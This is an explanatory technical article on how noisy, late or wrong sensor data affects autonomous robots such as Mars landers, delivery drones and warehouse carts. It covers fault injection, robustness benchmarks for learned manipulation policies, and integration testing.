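# Testing and monitoring autonomous robots that act on noisy or wrong sensor data

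## How sensor errors reach a robot's actions

An autonomous robot chooses and carries out its own actions using measurements from its sensors. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, planetary landers, warehouse carts and factory arms. The robot uses these measurements to compute a *state estimate* of its own position and motion and of the objects around it, and it acts on that estimate. Because the measurements are noisy, late, incomplete or sometimes wrong, engineers test how the robot behaves when they mislead it, and build monitors that check for misleading measurements while the robot is working.

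### The loop from sensing to acting

A robot takes sensor readings, turns them into a state estimate, plans a movement from that estimate, and moves. It often repeats these steps many times a second. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026) traces them in a restaurant robot. A localisation program combines distance readings from a laser scanner with odometry, a running tally of the robot's own motion, to estimate where the robot is. The motion planner uses that estimate, a map and information about obstacles to issue commands. These programs run at the same time but at different rates, so the planner can easily be using a position the robot has already left. An error in the scanner can pass through all these steps and affect the robot's movements even when every program works as intended.

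When the robot moves, its scanner measures from a new place. The robot therefore operates in a *closed loop*, in which its actions change what its sensors read next. A program that labels photographs has no such loop, because a wrong label doesn't change the next photograph. A robot that steers on a wrong estimate ends up in the wrong place, takes its next readings from there, and uses them to correct or over-correct its course. The error may die out over a few cycles, or each cycle may make it larger.

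Sensor errors endangered NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity on its sixth flight, in May 2021, and NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains how. An onboard inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation, and software adds up these measurements over time to estimate position, velocity and attitude, or orientation. Small errors add up too, so the software corrects its estimate using a downward-facing camera that takes 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software looks up the time of exposure, predicts where known ground features should appear at that moment, and treats any difference as an error in its estimate.

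About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's flight, the system lost one picture, and every later picture carried the wrong time. The software then compared each picture with a prediction for the wrong moment. It corrected for the differences, although no real error in the motion had caused them, and the controller tilted the helicopter to match. The next pictures showed this real tilting, again with the wrong time. The helicopter swung through more than 20 degrees of roll and pitch until the last part of the descent, when the software stops using the camera by design.

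### Kinds of sensor error

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. A *fault* is a defect in software, hardware or data that can lead to a failure, and a *failure* is behaviour that breaks a requirement. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a study of sensors that measure a car's surroundings, follows the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 in placing an *error* between the two, defined as a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one. There are different types of error, and the type largely determines what can be done about it.

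*Noise* is random error that varies from one reading to the next. Some noise is always present, and careless mechanical design adds more, such as when a sensor is mounted where it picks up the vehicle's vibration (ISO, 2022). Noise makes some readings too high and others too low, so averaging several readings reduces it. Averaging does not reduce *bias*, an error that stays the same or changes slowly over many readings. Inertial units can have a sizeable bias when they start up, which is why *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), a paper on testing the software of an autonomous racing car, includes a constant offset among the errors it injects.

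*Drift* is a bias that grows. For instance, heat and vibration can gradually move a car's sensors out of alignment. A state estimate can also drift even when no single reading is far off. The Mars rover Perseverance tracks its position by comparing camera images taken every few feet, and according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the tiny errors in each comparison can add up to 35 metres on a long drive. The main effect is that the rover covers less distance, because it stops early and waits for instructions if the estimate puts it too near dangerous ground. Since February 2026 it has been able to fix its position to within about 25 centimetres by matching a panorama against orbital maps. This method does not carry over the accumulated error, as even more careful odometry would.

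An *outlier* is an isolated reading far from the expected range. Radar produces outliers when its signal bounces off a reflective surface on the way and shows an obstacle where there is none, which Possenti and colleagues call a ghost target. If the reflective surface stays in view, the ghost target may persist and then look more like a real object than an outlier.

In a *dropout*, readings go missing. Ageing electronics in a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) can drop whole frames. A camera can also keep sending images that no longer contain enough useful information. Popular Science's *NASA is finishing its first off-world accident report* reports that on Ingenuity's last flight, in January 2024, the navigation system began to run short of trackable ground features about 20 seconds after takeoff, and the helicopter came down with enough sideways speed to damage its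 rotor blades. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, lists the related *stuck-at* error among the most common. The sensor keeps repeating one value, which, unlike a gap, looks like a valid reading.

*Delay* means that a correct value reaches the robot too late. Software can compensate for a known delay by projecting the reading forward in time, but this doesn't work if the timestamp is wrong, as it was on Ingenuity's sixth flight.

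*Saturation* occurs when the true quantity exceeds what the sensor can measure. It led to the loss of the European lander Schiaparelli in October 2016, as Tolker-Nielsen (2017) describes in *ExoMars 2016*, the European Space Agency's inquiry report. As the parachute filled, the lander swung back and forth, at times rotating faster than its inertial unit could measure. The unit raised a saturation flag. While the flag was set, the software assumed a steady rotation at the maximum rate the unit could measure and added it up over time, although the real motion kept reversing. The resulting estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, close to upside down.

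The radar altimeter later measured its distance to the ground correctly. The software converted that distance, *r*, to an altitude by computing *r* cos θ, where θ is the estimated angle between the radar's line of sight and the vertical. The estimate was 165 degrees, which has a cosine of about −0.97, so the software calculated that the lander was almost as far below the ground as it really was above it. The software released the parachute and, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. Schiaparelli fell the remaining 3.7 kilometres.

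Several sensors can also fail from *one cause*. On 16 December 2024 two Amazon MK30 delivery drones cut their motors in the air over an Oregon test range, four minutes apart, at heights of roughly 66 and 56 metres. False lidar readings had led the software to treat them as landed, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The official probable cause, in the copy of the US investigators' record on RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* page, is an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. (Claims Journal also brings in rain, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the final report found none in the area that day.)

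The older MK27 model had two contact switches underneath as well as the lidar, and its software reportedly confirmed a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon disputes that the switches would have prevented the crashes and says it has found other ways to do their job. Either way, voting protects only against errors that arise independently, so two extra lidars running the same faulty update could have agreed with the first one's wrong reading.

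The last kind of error is *misrecognised objects*. ISO describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on an open highway. The images and distance measurements may all be accurate in this case, with the error occurring only when software classifies the object.

### Randomness and ignorance

Some of these errors can be described with probabilities. An engineer can point a range finder at a wall a known distance away, take a thousand readings, and describe their scatter by a standard deviation. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a review of 195 studies by Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, finds that researchers also use probabilities to represent uncertainty in models of a robot and its environment. But the calculation covers only what someone put into the model, a limit illustrated by the loss of the Schiaparelli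 Mars lander.

Before the flight, engineers had run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a simulated descent many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. Their parachute model left out the pulsing of a canopy's area at supersonic speed. The inquiry concluded that this pulsing could by itself explain the high rotation rates, and when NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed model, many runs exceeded the inertial unit's limit. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if one model is unrepresentative, the results "become meaningless". More runs of the original simulation would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

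An untested assumption about the saturation flag did as much damage. The team believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured it when the unit was delivered, and it lasted far too long. If it had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded.

Some of this was foreseeable. Earlier wind-tunnel tests and NASA's flight experience pointed to violent parachute motion, and one of the team's own simulated descents had produced rotation above 150 degrees per second, but the team did not look more closely at what would happen in a worse combination of conditions. Engineers can reduce this kind of ignorance by asking what the model omits, but not by running more simulations of the same model.

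### Sensors that work and still mislead

The inquiry found no sign of a malfunction in Schiaparelli's inertial unit. A safety method that looks only for broken parts can miss this kind of failure. ISO 26262 is mainly such a method. It assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe and addresses faults that make the electronics depart from it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise without such faults.

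ISO 21448 attributes such failures to a *functional insufficiency*. This may be a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a *performance insufficiency*, a limit of technical capability such as a short perception range. The insufficiency is harmless until a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance of the drive, activates it. In the braking example, the insufficiency is the classifier's limited accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign on this highway look like a car. The braking system might still have met its entire specification.

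The distinction between the two standards is less clear than it looks. ISO acknowledges that insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but separates the two because they need different remedies. Possenti and colleagues call both fog and a failing laser diode "faults", since both corrupt the data that the perception software receives. That seems reasonable for designing a monitor, but less so for deciding what to repair, because replacing the lidar fixes a failing diode but doesn't help with fog. The standard applies only to road vehicles in series production, and ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision, but the idea can be applied fairly easily to drones and landers.

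### What "robust" means

A robot behaves *robustly* when it meets a stated requirement under a stated range of errors. The word means little unless both are specified. Chur and colleagues require that their restaurant robot not crash into people and not exceed 0.8 metres per second, both of which can be tested. Whether a robot counts as robust can depend on which requirement is chosen. The designers of the Ingenuity helicopter had given its controller a generous margin against errors, including timing errors. On its sixth flight it landed safely within about 5 metres of its target, but it would have failed a requirement to fly level.

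A test can cover a smaller range of errors than its settings specify. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) simulated a robot arm that picks up blocks using out-of-date observations. An observation half a second old placed the block 2.5 centimetres above its true position, an error the gripper could tolerate. The settings called for delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulation had stored only half a second of history when the arm's planner requested it, so every run used the same half-second delay. The experiment supports robustness to that delay when the block has just settled on a table, but provides no evidence about delays of 1.5 seconds or blocks on a moving belt.

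Engineers can check such a claim before the robot goes into use and watch for violations afterwards. In *testing*, they choose the errors and know the true state of the world, so they can tell exactly how wrong the robot was, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible cases. *Monitoring* during use covers the conditions the robot meets, including ones no tester imagined. Because a monitor has no access to the true state, it must rely on other readings, predictions and physical plausibility, and it must raise an alarm while there is still time to act.

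### A cart that has to stop

In this example, a warehouse cart drives towards an obstacle at 2 m/s and must stop without touching it. The brakes engage 0.2 seconds after the command, and the cart then slows at 2 m/s². It covers 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m during the delay and 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.0 m while braking, so it needs 1.4 m to stop. A range finder on the front gives 10 readings a second, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 m. The cart brakes when a reading falls to 1.8 m, which leaves a margin of 0.4 m.

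The cart travels 0.2 m between readings, so even a perfect sensor can use up 0.2 m of the margin before it first reports a distance below 1.8 m. A constant bias that makes readings 0.2 m too long can then use up the rest. Two lost readings at the wrong moment can use up the whole margin.

Suppose the bias is 0.5 m. Ignoring the gap between readings, the cart brakes at a true distance of 1.3 m and hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s. Readings that arrive 0.25 seconds late have the same effect, because the cart covers 0.5 m in that time. At this speed, nobody could tell from the collision alone which error caused it. At half the speed, the delay would cause an error of only 0.25 m, but the bias would still be 0.5 m.

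Averaging reduces noise but adds delay. If the cart averages its last four readings, the standard deviation falls by half, to 0.05 m. But those readings are on average 0.15 seconds old, and the cart moves 0.3 m in that time. The averaged distance is therefore 0.3 m too long while the cart keeps its speed, which uses up three quarters of the margin.

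## Adding noise and faults to tests

Sensors mostly work during a test, so an engineer who wants to see how a robot copes with bad data usually has to corrupt its readings or messages deliberately. This is called *fault injection*. The result depends heavily on which errors the engineer picks, and a poor choice can make a dangerous robot look safe.

### From recorded errors to a test

The errors added in tests should come from recordings where possible. For the warehouse cart, the engineer can estimate the noise, bias and dropout rate from readings logged while the cart is parked at several known distances from a wall. Successive errors may also be correlated. If one reading that is too long tends to follow another, averaging helps less than expected, and a model that draws each error independently will understate the danger. A parked cart doesn't vibrate, so the engineer also needs recordings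 from real drives, with a more accurate instrument measuring the true distance.

The next choice is where to inject the error. Suppose the cart averages its last four readings and one of them is 2 m too long. If the engineer injects that error into the raw signal, the average moves by only 0.5 m, but if it goes into the message that carries the average to the planner, the planner receives an average that is off by the full 2 m. Corrupting the raw signal tests every program that might dilute or reject the bad reading, but it can require a modified driver or simulator. Messages between components are easier to corrupt, often without changing the source code. Corrupting the state estimate itself isolates the planner, but the engineer then has to guess which errors the estimator would pass on. For instance, a brief loss of inertial data may reach the planner as a growing position error rather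 than a gap.

The engineer then chooses the error's size, timing and correlation. For example, a lost reading matters to the cart at the braking point, but not 10 m from the obstacle. Finally, the engineer needs a *test oracle*, a rule for deciding whether a run passed or failed. For the cart, the rule is that it must not touch the obstacle. Running the same scenario without the injected error also helps, because a robot that fails both times may have some other problem.

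### Noise and bias in the cart

The cart brakes when a reading is 1.8 m or less, and it needs 1.4 m to stop. It takes a reading every 0.2 m. Suppose these readings fall at true distances of 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 m. Braking at 1.4 m is just in time, so the cart brakes too late only if the readings at 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4 m all exceed 1.8 m.

With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 m, the reading at 1.8 m is too high half the time. The reading at 1.6 m has to be too high by at least two standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.0228, and the reading at 1.4 m by at least four, which has a probability of 0.0000317. The probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.0228 × 0.0000317, or about 4 in 10 million. An engineer who simulated 10,000 approaches would almost certainly see no failure.

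With a constant bias of +0.5 m, the cart reads 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9 m at those three points and first brakes at a true distance of 1.2 m, where it reads 1.7 m. It hits the obstacle every time, at about 0.9 m/s.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the noise rarely produces an error as large as 0.5 m. But correlation matters even when the errors have the same spread. Suppose the engineer draws one error per run, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and adds it to every reading in that run. The cart brakes too late whenever this error exceeds 0.4 m, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. That is nearly 90 times as often as with independent noise, although a histogram of the errors over many runs would look the same.

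| Error added to the range finder | Runs in which the cart brakes too late |
|---|---|
| Independent noise, standard deviation 0.1 m | about 4 in 10 million |
| One random offset per run, standard deviation 0.1 m | about 3 in 100,000 |
| Constant bias of +0.5 m plus independent noise | about 84 in 100 |
| Constant bias of +0.5 m alone | every run |

Adding noise to the bias makes the cart look slightly better, because about one time in six the noise pulls a reading below 1.8 m early enough for the cart to stop. Those passes are due to chance and don't show that the braking software can handle the bias. Random draws also find the rare failures in the top two rows slowly, and engineers have automated methods that search for damaging errors directly.

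### Impossible values in live messages

An error model fitted to a working sensor omits values that the sensor would never produce but broken software sometimes does. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) studies the damage these values can cause. The research team, at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center, built ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures) and used it over five years to test 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and unmanned land, sea and air vehicles.

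ASTAA intercepts the live messages that a robot's programs send one another, changes chosen fields, and passes everything else through. Each test is a list of rules, and each rule sets one field to a given value in all messages of a given type on a given channel between two times. ASTAA picks the times at random and takes the values from a dictionary of exceptional values for each data type. For numbers, these include the largest integer the type can hold and NaN ("not a number"), which computers return for undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero.

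Testers have to add noise and faults while the robot is running, because the later readings in an altered recording would not reflect the robot's reaction to the change. But some components, such as a library that converts coordinates, have no feedback, so the team could safely test them with altered recordings. The team found more than half of the project's bugs by testing subsystems.

ASTAA's oracle checks whether any program crashes or hangs, and whether the robot breaks a *safety invariant*, a condition that must hold whatever the input. For example, the robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. The engineers derive these invariants from each system's safety requirements. About 69% of the bugs the team analysed showed up as a crash or a hang, partly because some of the systems had no safety specification to check. In one system that had a specification, 64% of the bugs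 violated it without causing a crash or a hang.

The analysis covers more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. One bad value in one field, sent once, was enough to trigger 42% of them. Another 22% needed several bad fields, but still only one bad message. Sending that message to an idle robot would often not have exposed the bug, though. Of the 133 bugs for which the team could determine this, 74 needed other messages to bring the robot into the right state beforehand, to keep it running until the damage showed, or both. One vehicle exceeded its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared the limit with the signed speed, and a negative speed is below any positive limit.

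Another robot kept accelerating when its speed value was NaN. Its software tested whether the speed was above the limit, and the test returned false because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A check that allowed acceleration only if the speed was below the limit would have failed safely.

Simple input checks would have prevented most of these bugs. Hutchison and colleagues count 58 that the software would have avoided by checking individual values, for instance by rejecting NaN or anything out of range. Another 40 required checking that values agreed with each other, such as an array's stated size and its height times its width. Only 14 would have got past such checks. The developers of one robot arm dismissed a bug report because the input that triggered the bug seemed implausible. A few weeks later they triggered it by accident on the real robot, and the arm seriously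 damaged an expensive tool.

These numbers come mostly from prototypes, and the team did not compare ASTAA with other ways of testing. The checks would also accept a sensor reading of 2.3 m for an obstacle 1.8 m away, because 2.3 m is an ordinary number well within range. ASTAA's results are therefore good evidence about impossible values but much weaker evidence about bias or drift.

### Sensor failures in drone autopilots

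Many fault-injection studies test drone autopilots, partly because two widely used ones, ArduPilot and PX4, are open source. A failed sensor can matter far more during landing than in level flight, so testers need to vary when it fails. *Avis* (2021) describes a tool that spreads simulated sensor failures across the autopilot's operating modes. The tool found 2.4 times as many unsafe conditions per simulation as an earlier fault-injection method called BFI. It also found 10 previously unknown bugs in how the two autopilots handle failures of the inertial unit and GPS, though developers had confirmed only two of them when the paper appeared.

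The length of a failure matters too. In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), researchers disrupted the simulated inertial unit's driver for one second while ArduPilot flew a drone in a straight line. Depending on the attack, the drone strayed 1 to 16 metres from its path on average. ArduPilot's default failsafe, a fallback that depends on the health of the state estimate, needs at least one second to detect a problem, so a disturbance about a second long can end before the fallback starts. Tests that only switch a sensor off permanently would miss this, because the failsafe then has time to start.

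Both studies ran the autopilot's software on an ordinary computer. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) instead used *hardware in the loop*, in which a real flight controller flies a simulated aircraft. Weak, interrupted and falsified GPS signals during level flight all disrupted the drone's mission, though the drone could still land.

### Corrupting what a learned policy sees

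Researchers often corrupt camera and lidar data after recording it. They add blur, fog or glare to the images, delete or shift points in the lidar scans, and count how many objects a detector still finds. This is quick and allows exact comparisons between detectors. But, as with any altered recording, the robot's response to the corrupted data can't change what its sensors record next.

Many benchmarks for robot arms run in simulation, so the robot's actions affect its later sensor data. They test *learned policies*, neural networks that map sensor data, and often an instruction, directly to actions. Many start from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expands LIBERO to 10,030 variants by changing the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the object layout, the lighting, the background, the wording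 of the instruction, or the *sensor noise*, which here means distortions of the camera image such as blur. The policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO runs but 69.6% of LIBERO-Plus runs. Its success rate was 75.8% under sensor noise and 31.9% from a different starting pose.

Scores have since risen a good deal, though unevenly. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *CogACT2* that a fairly small policy scored 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent policy, ABot-M0, scored 96.75% on LIBERO but 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus.

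A high overall score can also hide poor performance under sensor noise. The policy in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) scores 72.7% overall, compared with 53.6% for the older policy π0. Under sensor noise, however, it scores only 55.2%, compared with 79.0% for π0. Someone fitting a robot arm with a cheap, noisy camera might reasonably prefer π0.

A model may also score well because it was trained on the same kinds of change that the test uses. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under altered conditions. The model's success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses.

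LIBERO-Plus puts most of its changes into the scene or the image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, also corrupt the arm's readings of its own position and the commands on their way to the motors. They give exact sizes for 22 kinds of error at three levels. Noise in the gripper's estimated position, for example, has a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 cm. They run each task with and without the error from the same starting state and compute

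R = (success rate with the error) / (success rate without it).

Seven policies that succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean runs fell to between 40% and 63%. R averaged 39% with noise in the gripper's position and orientation, 48% when commands arrived one, three or five steps late, and 70% when 5%, 10% or 20% of commands were dropped. Every policy did better with dropped commands than with late ones. An arm whose commands are all late, like the cart with the constant bias, gets no correct ones in between to help it recover.

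Averages over policies can also mislead. Motion blur left an average R of 46%, but individual policies ranged from 2% to 69%. Severity levels can differ in the kind of error as well as its amount. When Chen and colleagues remove the arm's readings of its own position, the mildest level replaces 10% of them with the previous value, while the two stronger levels replace half or all of them with zeros. A policy might therefore fail at the medium level because of the zeros, even if it could have tolerated the missing readings. At the strongest level, three policies nearly always failed, while the other four did about as well as before. Those four may be robust, or they may make little use of these readings.

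### Passing a test by ignoring the sensor

This ambiguity affects every corruption test. Blurring the image makes no difference to a policy that ignores its camera. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that several leading policies partly ignored their cameras. LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks, so a policy can succeed by repeating memorised movements. When the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that a policy was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually was and tried to grasp it. When they moved the objects in one group of tasks, two of three policies never succeeded, and the third, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time.

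*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six policies with the target object partly or wholly masked in the camera images, and they still succeeded in 81% to 93% of runs. But when the researchers put a different object in the target's usual place, the best policy succeeded only 22% of the time. The policies had probably been reaching for a familiar location, which would have inflated their scores on the masked images. Tests of whether a policy tolerates a degraded camera should therefore include scenes where the right movement is different and only the camera can reveal this.

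Newer policies do better on such scenes. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reasons in text before each movement and learns by trial and error, without human demonstrations. Given a new task in a familiar scene, it succeeded in 57.4% of runs, against 0.75% for π0.5. Across the four kinds of change taken from LIBERO-PRO, the gap was much smaller, with the new model succeeding in 62.1% of runs and π0.5 in 53.3%. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the new model succeeded in only 74.4% of runs, while π0.5 reaches about 97%. The new model seems to have lost some reliability on familiar tasks in exchange for responding better to what is in front of it.

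### What standard corruption sets miss

Most corruption sets make an image worse but keep it up to date and consistent with the robot's other cameras. *LIBERO-VPro* compares ten earlier benchmarks, none of which tests a delayed or frozen camera, a missing camera view, or two cameras that contradict each other. These errors are among the most harmful. When one of the two cameras showed old images, the six policies' success rates fell from at least 92% to between 17% and 35%. An old image is still sharp, so a check on image quality wouldn't catch it.

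The same researchers ran 200 trials on a real arm, ten for each combination of policy, task and condition. With the external camera blacked out, neither of the two policies succeeded more than once in ten trials on either task. When they delayed that camera by one planning cycle, π0.5 dropped from ten successes to two on a pick-and-place task, but the policy still succeeded all ten times on a shorter task that only involved moving an object across. Even with only ten trials, a drop from ten to two is unlikely to be due to chance. A claim that a policy tolerates a certain delay therefore needs to name the task.

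Few benchmarks separate errors that last for a whole run from errors that come and go. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies on both. Timing changes that lasted the whole run, such as a fixed delay or a different control rate, left 15 of the 17 with a success rate of 5% or less. Temporary spikes in delay were much less damaging, and the five policies with detailed results still succeeded in 80% to 89% of runs. The comparison is rough because the benchmark sets the size of each error separately for each task, and the lasting changes include more than delay. Still, it suggests that testing only brief disturbances would greatly overstate how well these policies handle timing errors.

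Testers also tend to inject one error at a time, although rain, for example, can affect a camera and a lidar together. If two errors *a* and *b* reduced success independently, the success rate with both would be

S(a and b) = S(a) × S(b) / S(neither).

A policy that succeeds 97% of the time normally, 77% with image noise and 60% with a shifted camera should succeed about 48% of the time with both, if the two errors act independently (0.77 × 0.60 / 0.97). Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each pair, and the policy consistently did worse than this formula predicts. Estimates based on single errors are therefore likely to overstate how well a policy handles combinations.

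*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a much larger drop. Five policies each succeeded in at least 70% of runs when the researchers changed only how an object fits into its container, and in at least 87% when they changed only an object's colour. With both changes together, success fell to 9–13%. Such a large drop is surprising for a colour change. The benchmark has eight evaluation tasks, and all five scores are close to one in eight, so the combination may have left only one task solvable. Someone should rule that out before attributing the drop to the policies.

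The usual scoring method also has gaps. LIBERO-MOR weights every kind of error equally in its total, but Chen and colleagues point out that a robot with frequent communication delays needs a different weighting from one that works in poor light. These benchmarks also judge a run mainly by whether the robot completed its task, so an arm that stops safely because its camera has frozen gets the same zero as one that sweeps a glass off the table. To distinguish the two, a tester has to add safety conditions like those ASTAA checks.

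## Integration testing, from components to the whole robot

An engineer can inject the same sensor error into one function, a group of programs or a complete robot, and may find different faults at each level. Testing usually starts with individual components, where a fault is easiest to trace, and works up to the whole robot. An *integration test* checks whether components that work alone also work together.

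### Test levels

The smallest tests check a single function. The function that decides when the warehouse cart brakes takes a distance and returns a command, so an engineer can try 1.79 m, 1.81 m and NaN in a fraction of a second, without a cart. These tests can catch a badly written comparison, but they can't reveal that the distance is half a second old when the function receives it on a working cart.

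A component test runs one complete program, such as the one that averages the cart's range readings. The engineer can feed it a series with gaps and outliers and measure how much delay the averaging adds. The test is less useful if the engineer guesses wrong about what the neighbouring programs send.

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs exchange messages. According to Chur and colleagues, the ROS documentation advises developers to keep calculations apart from message handling and to replace hardware with simulated substitutes, so that tests give the same result every time. These practices make small tests much easier to write, but they remove the timing variations that cause some sensor errors when the robot is in use.

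When several components exchange messages, a test can expose mismatches between them. One program might send millimetres while another expects metres, or two programs might read different clocks. Each program may still pass all its own tests, because it does what its developer intended.

Running the full software in a simulator allows closed-loop testing, in which the robot's actions affect its later sensor readings. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) tests the real control program of a robot that hands table legs to a person. The robot should let go of a leg only if its sensors for gaze, hand position and pull on the leg all indicate that the person is ready. A separate monitor for each requirement runs alongside the program and flags any violation.

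The simulation reduced each sensor to "ready" or "not ready", which gives eight combinations. The tests could therefore show whether the program released a leg on the wrong combination, but not how often a noisy pressure sensor would wrongly read "ready". A simulator produces only the sensor errors built into it, and whether those errors are realistic has to be checked separately.

Running the software on the robot's real electronics can expose overloaded processors, faulty drivers and wiring errors. But if a simulator still supplies the sensor readings, the test can't show how a real lidar responds to a shiny floor. A field trial can test the real lidar on that floor, but the engineer rarely knows the robot's exact position, and a rare sensor error may never occur. Chur and colleagues note that when a robot fails at this stage, it often remains unclear whether one component, an interaction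 between components or the overall design is responsible.

Researchers have published little about integration testing for robots. Of the 247 papers on robot testing that Chur and colleagues considered, 43 deal mainly with testing in simulation, 7 with integration tests and 3 with tests of single functions or other small units. Companies may well write integration tests without publishing anything about them. The sorting also involved a good deal of judgement, and two team members who independently screened the same 60 titles agreed on only half. But the team searched by hand for topics that its database search had covered poorly, so it is unlikely to have missed a large literature on integration tests.

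### An integration test for the cart

A test case has four parts: the state before the test, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. In an example from Chur and colleagues, their restaurant robot starts in the kitchen with its map loaded and its position known, and receives the coordinates of Table 3. It must get there without hitting anything or exceeding its speed limit. At the end it must stand within 0.3 m of the table and report that it has finished.

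That test would show whether the robot arrives, but it could easily miss a position estimate that is always off by 0.2 m. A narrower test can check the chain from perception to planning for this kind of error.

Suppose the warehouse cart drives straight towards a pallet at 2 m/s. Its scanner sits 0.5 m behind its front edge. A perception program finds the pallet in the scans, a localisation program uses wheel odometry to track the cart's position on a map, and a planner combines their outputs. The planner should brake when the front edge is 1.8 m from the pallet, and the cart needs 1.4 m to stop. The engineer runs the three real programs with a small test program that supplies the sensor messages and receives the planner's commands.

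1. **Start-up.** The engineer starts the three programs in a different order on each run. The planner must keep the cart still until localisation has reported a valid position. The test waits for that report, because a fixed wait of, say, five seconds might be too short on a busy computer.

2. **Inputs.** The front edge starts 10 m from the pallet, so the first scan shows a distance of 10.5 m. Later scans and odometry messages match a steady 2 m/s. The first runs contain no noise, so any error in the result comes from the software.

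3. **Message rates and timestamps.** The test program sends 10 scans and 50 odometry messages a second, each stamped with the time of measurement. It checks how many of them reach the planner and how old they are when the planner uses them. In a second set of runs, every scan arrives 0.25 seconds late but carries the correct timestamp. Software that looks up where the cart was at the time of the scan will still place the pallet correctly. Software that uses the cart's position when the scan arrives will place the pallet 0.5 m too far away.

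4. **Coordinate frames and units.** The planner has to subtract the 0.5 m between the scanner and the front edge. If it doesn't, the effect is the same as a bias of +0.5 m, although the scanner is working perfectly. The engineer also repeats the test with the cart heading at 30 degrees to the map's axes. At a heading of zero, a mix-up between degrees and radians makes no difference, and at 45 degrees a mix-up between sine and cosine makes none.

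5. **Expected outcome.** The front edge is 1.8 m from the pallet after 4.1 seconds, and after 4.3 seconds the cart can no longer stop in time. The test passes if the first brake command comes between 4.0 and 4.3 seconds. Forgetting the scanner's offset, or misusing the late timestamps, delays the command to about 4.35 seconds, so either fault fails the test.

6. **Repeated runs.** The engineer runs the test perhaps a hundred times, some of them while other programs keep the computer busy, and records every braking time. If the times range from 4.11 to 4.28 seconds, every run has passed, but the slowest leaves almost no room for sensor noise.

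The test has to end at the first brake command, because after that the real cart would slow down while the prepared messages continue as if it were still moving at 2 m/s.

### Replaying recorded data

Recorded messages have the same limitation. Engineers often save a robot's sensor data during a drive and play it back to a new version of the software. This takes little effort, and the data contains noise from real surroundings. It is a good way to check whether a new perception program still detects the pallet in last week's scans.

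However, a replay can't show whether the cart would have stopped, because the new version's commands don't change the recorded sensor data. Suppose the recorded cart braked at 1.8 m and came to rest 0.4 m from the pallet. If the new version has a fault and never brakes, the recorded distances still fall to 0.4 m and stay there, so a test that looks for contact with the pallet passes. If the recorded cart hit the pallet, every replay ends in a collision, even after the engineer has fixed the fault.

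A recording made with the old software is reliable for testing the new software only until the new version issues a different command. An engineer can compare the two versions' commands to find when they diverge, but needs a simulator or a robot to learn what would have happened next.

Replays can also cause timing problems. A program that checks message times against the computer's current clock may discard all of last week's messages as too old unless the engineer replays the recorded clock with them. A replay on a fast desktop computer can hide delays that occur on the robot's slower processor.

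### Tests that pass on one run and fail on the next

A test can give different results on two runs even if nobody has changed anything. Small differences in processor load change the order in which a robot's programs do things. In a *race condition*, the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. Suppose the cart's planner runs every 50 milliseconds. It immediately uses a scan that arrives just before it runs, but a scan that arrives just after waits 50 milliseconds, while the cart travels another 10 cm. Simulators can also add variation, and Chur and colleagues report that they may produce different results on different computers.

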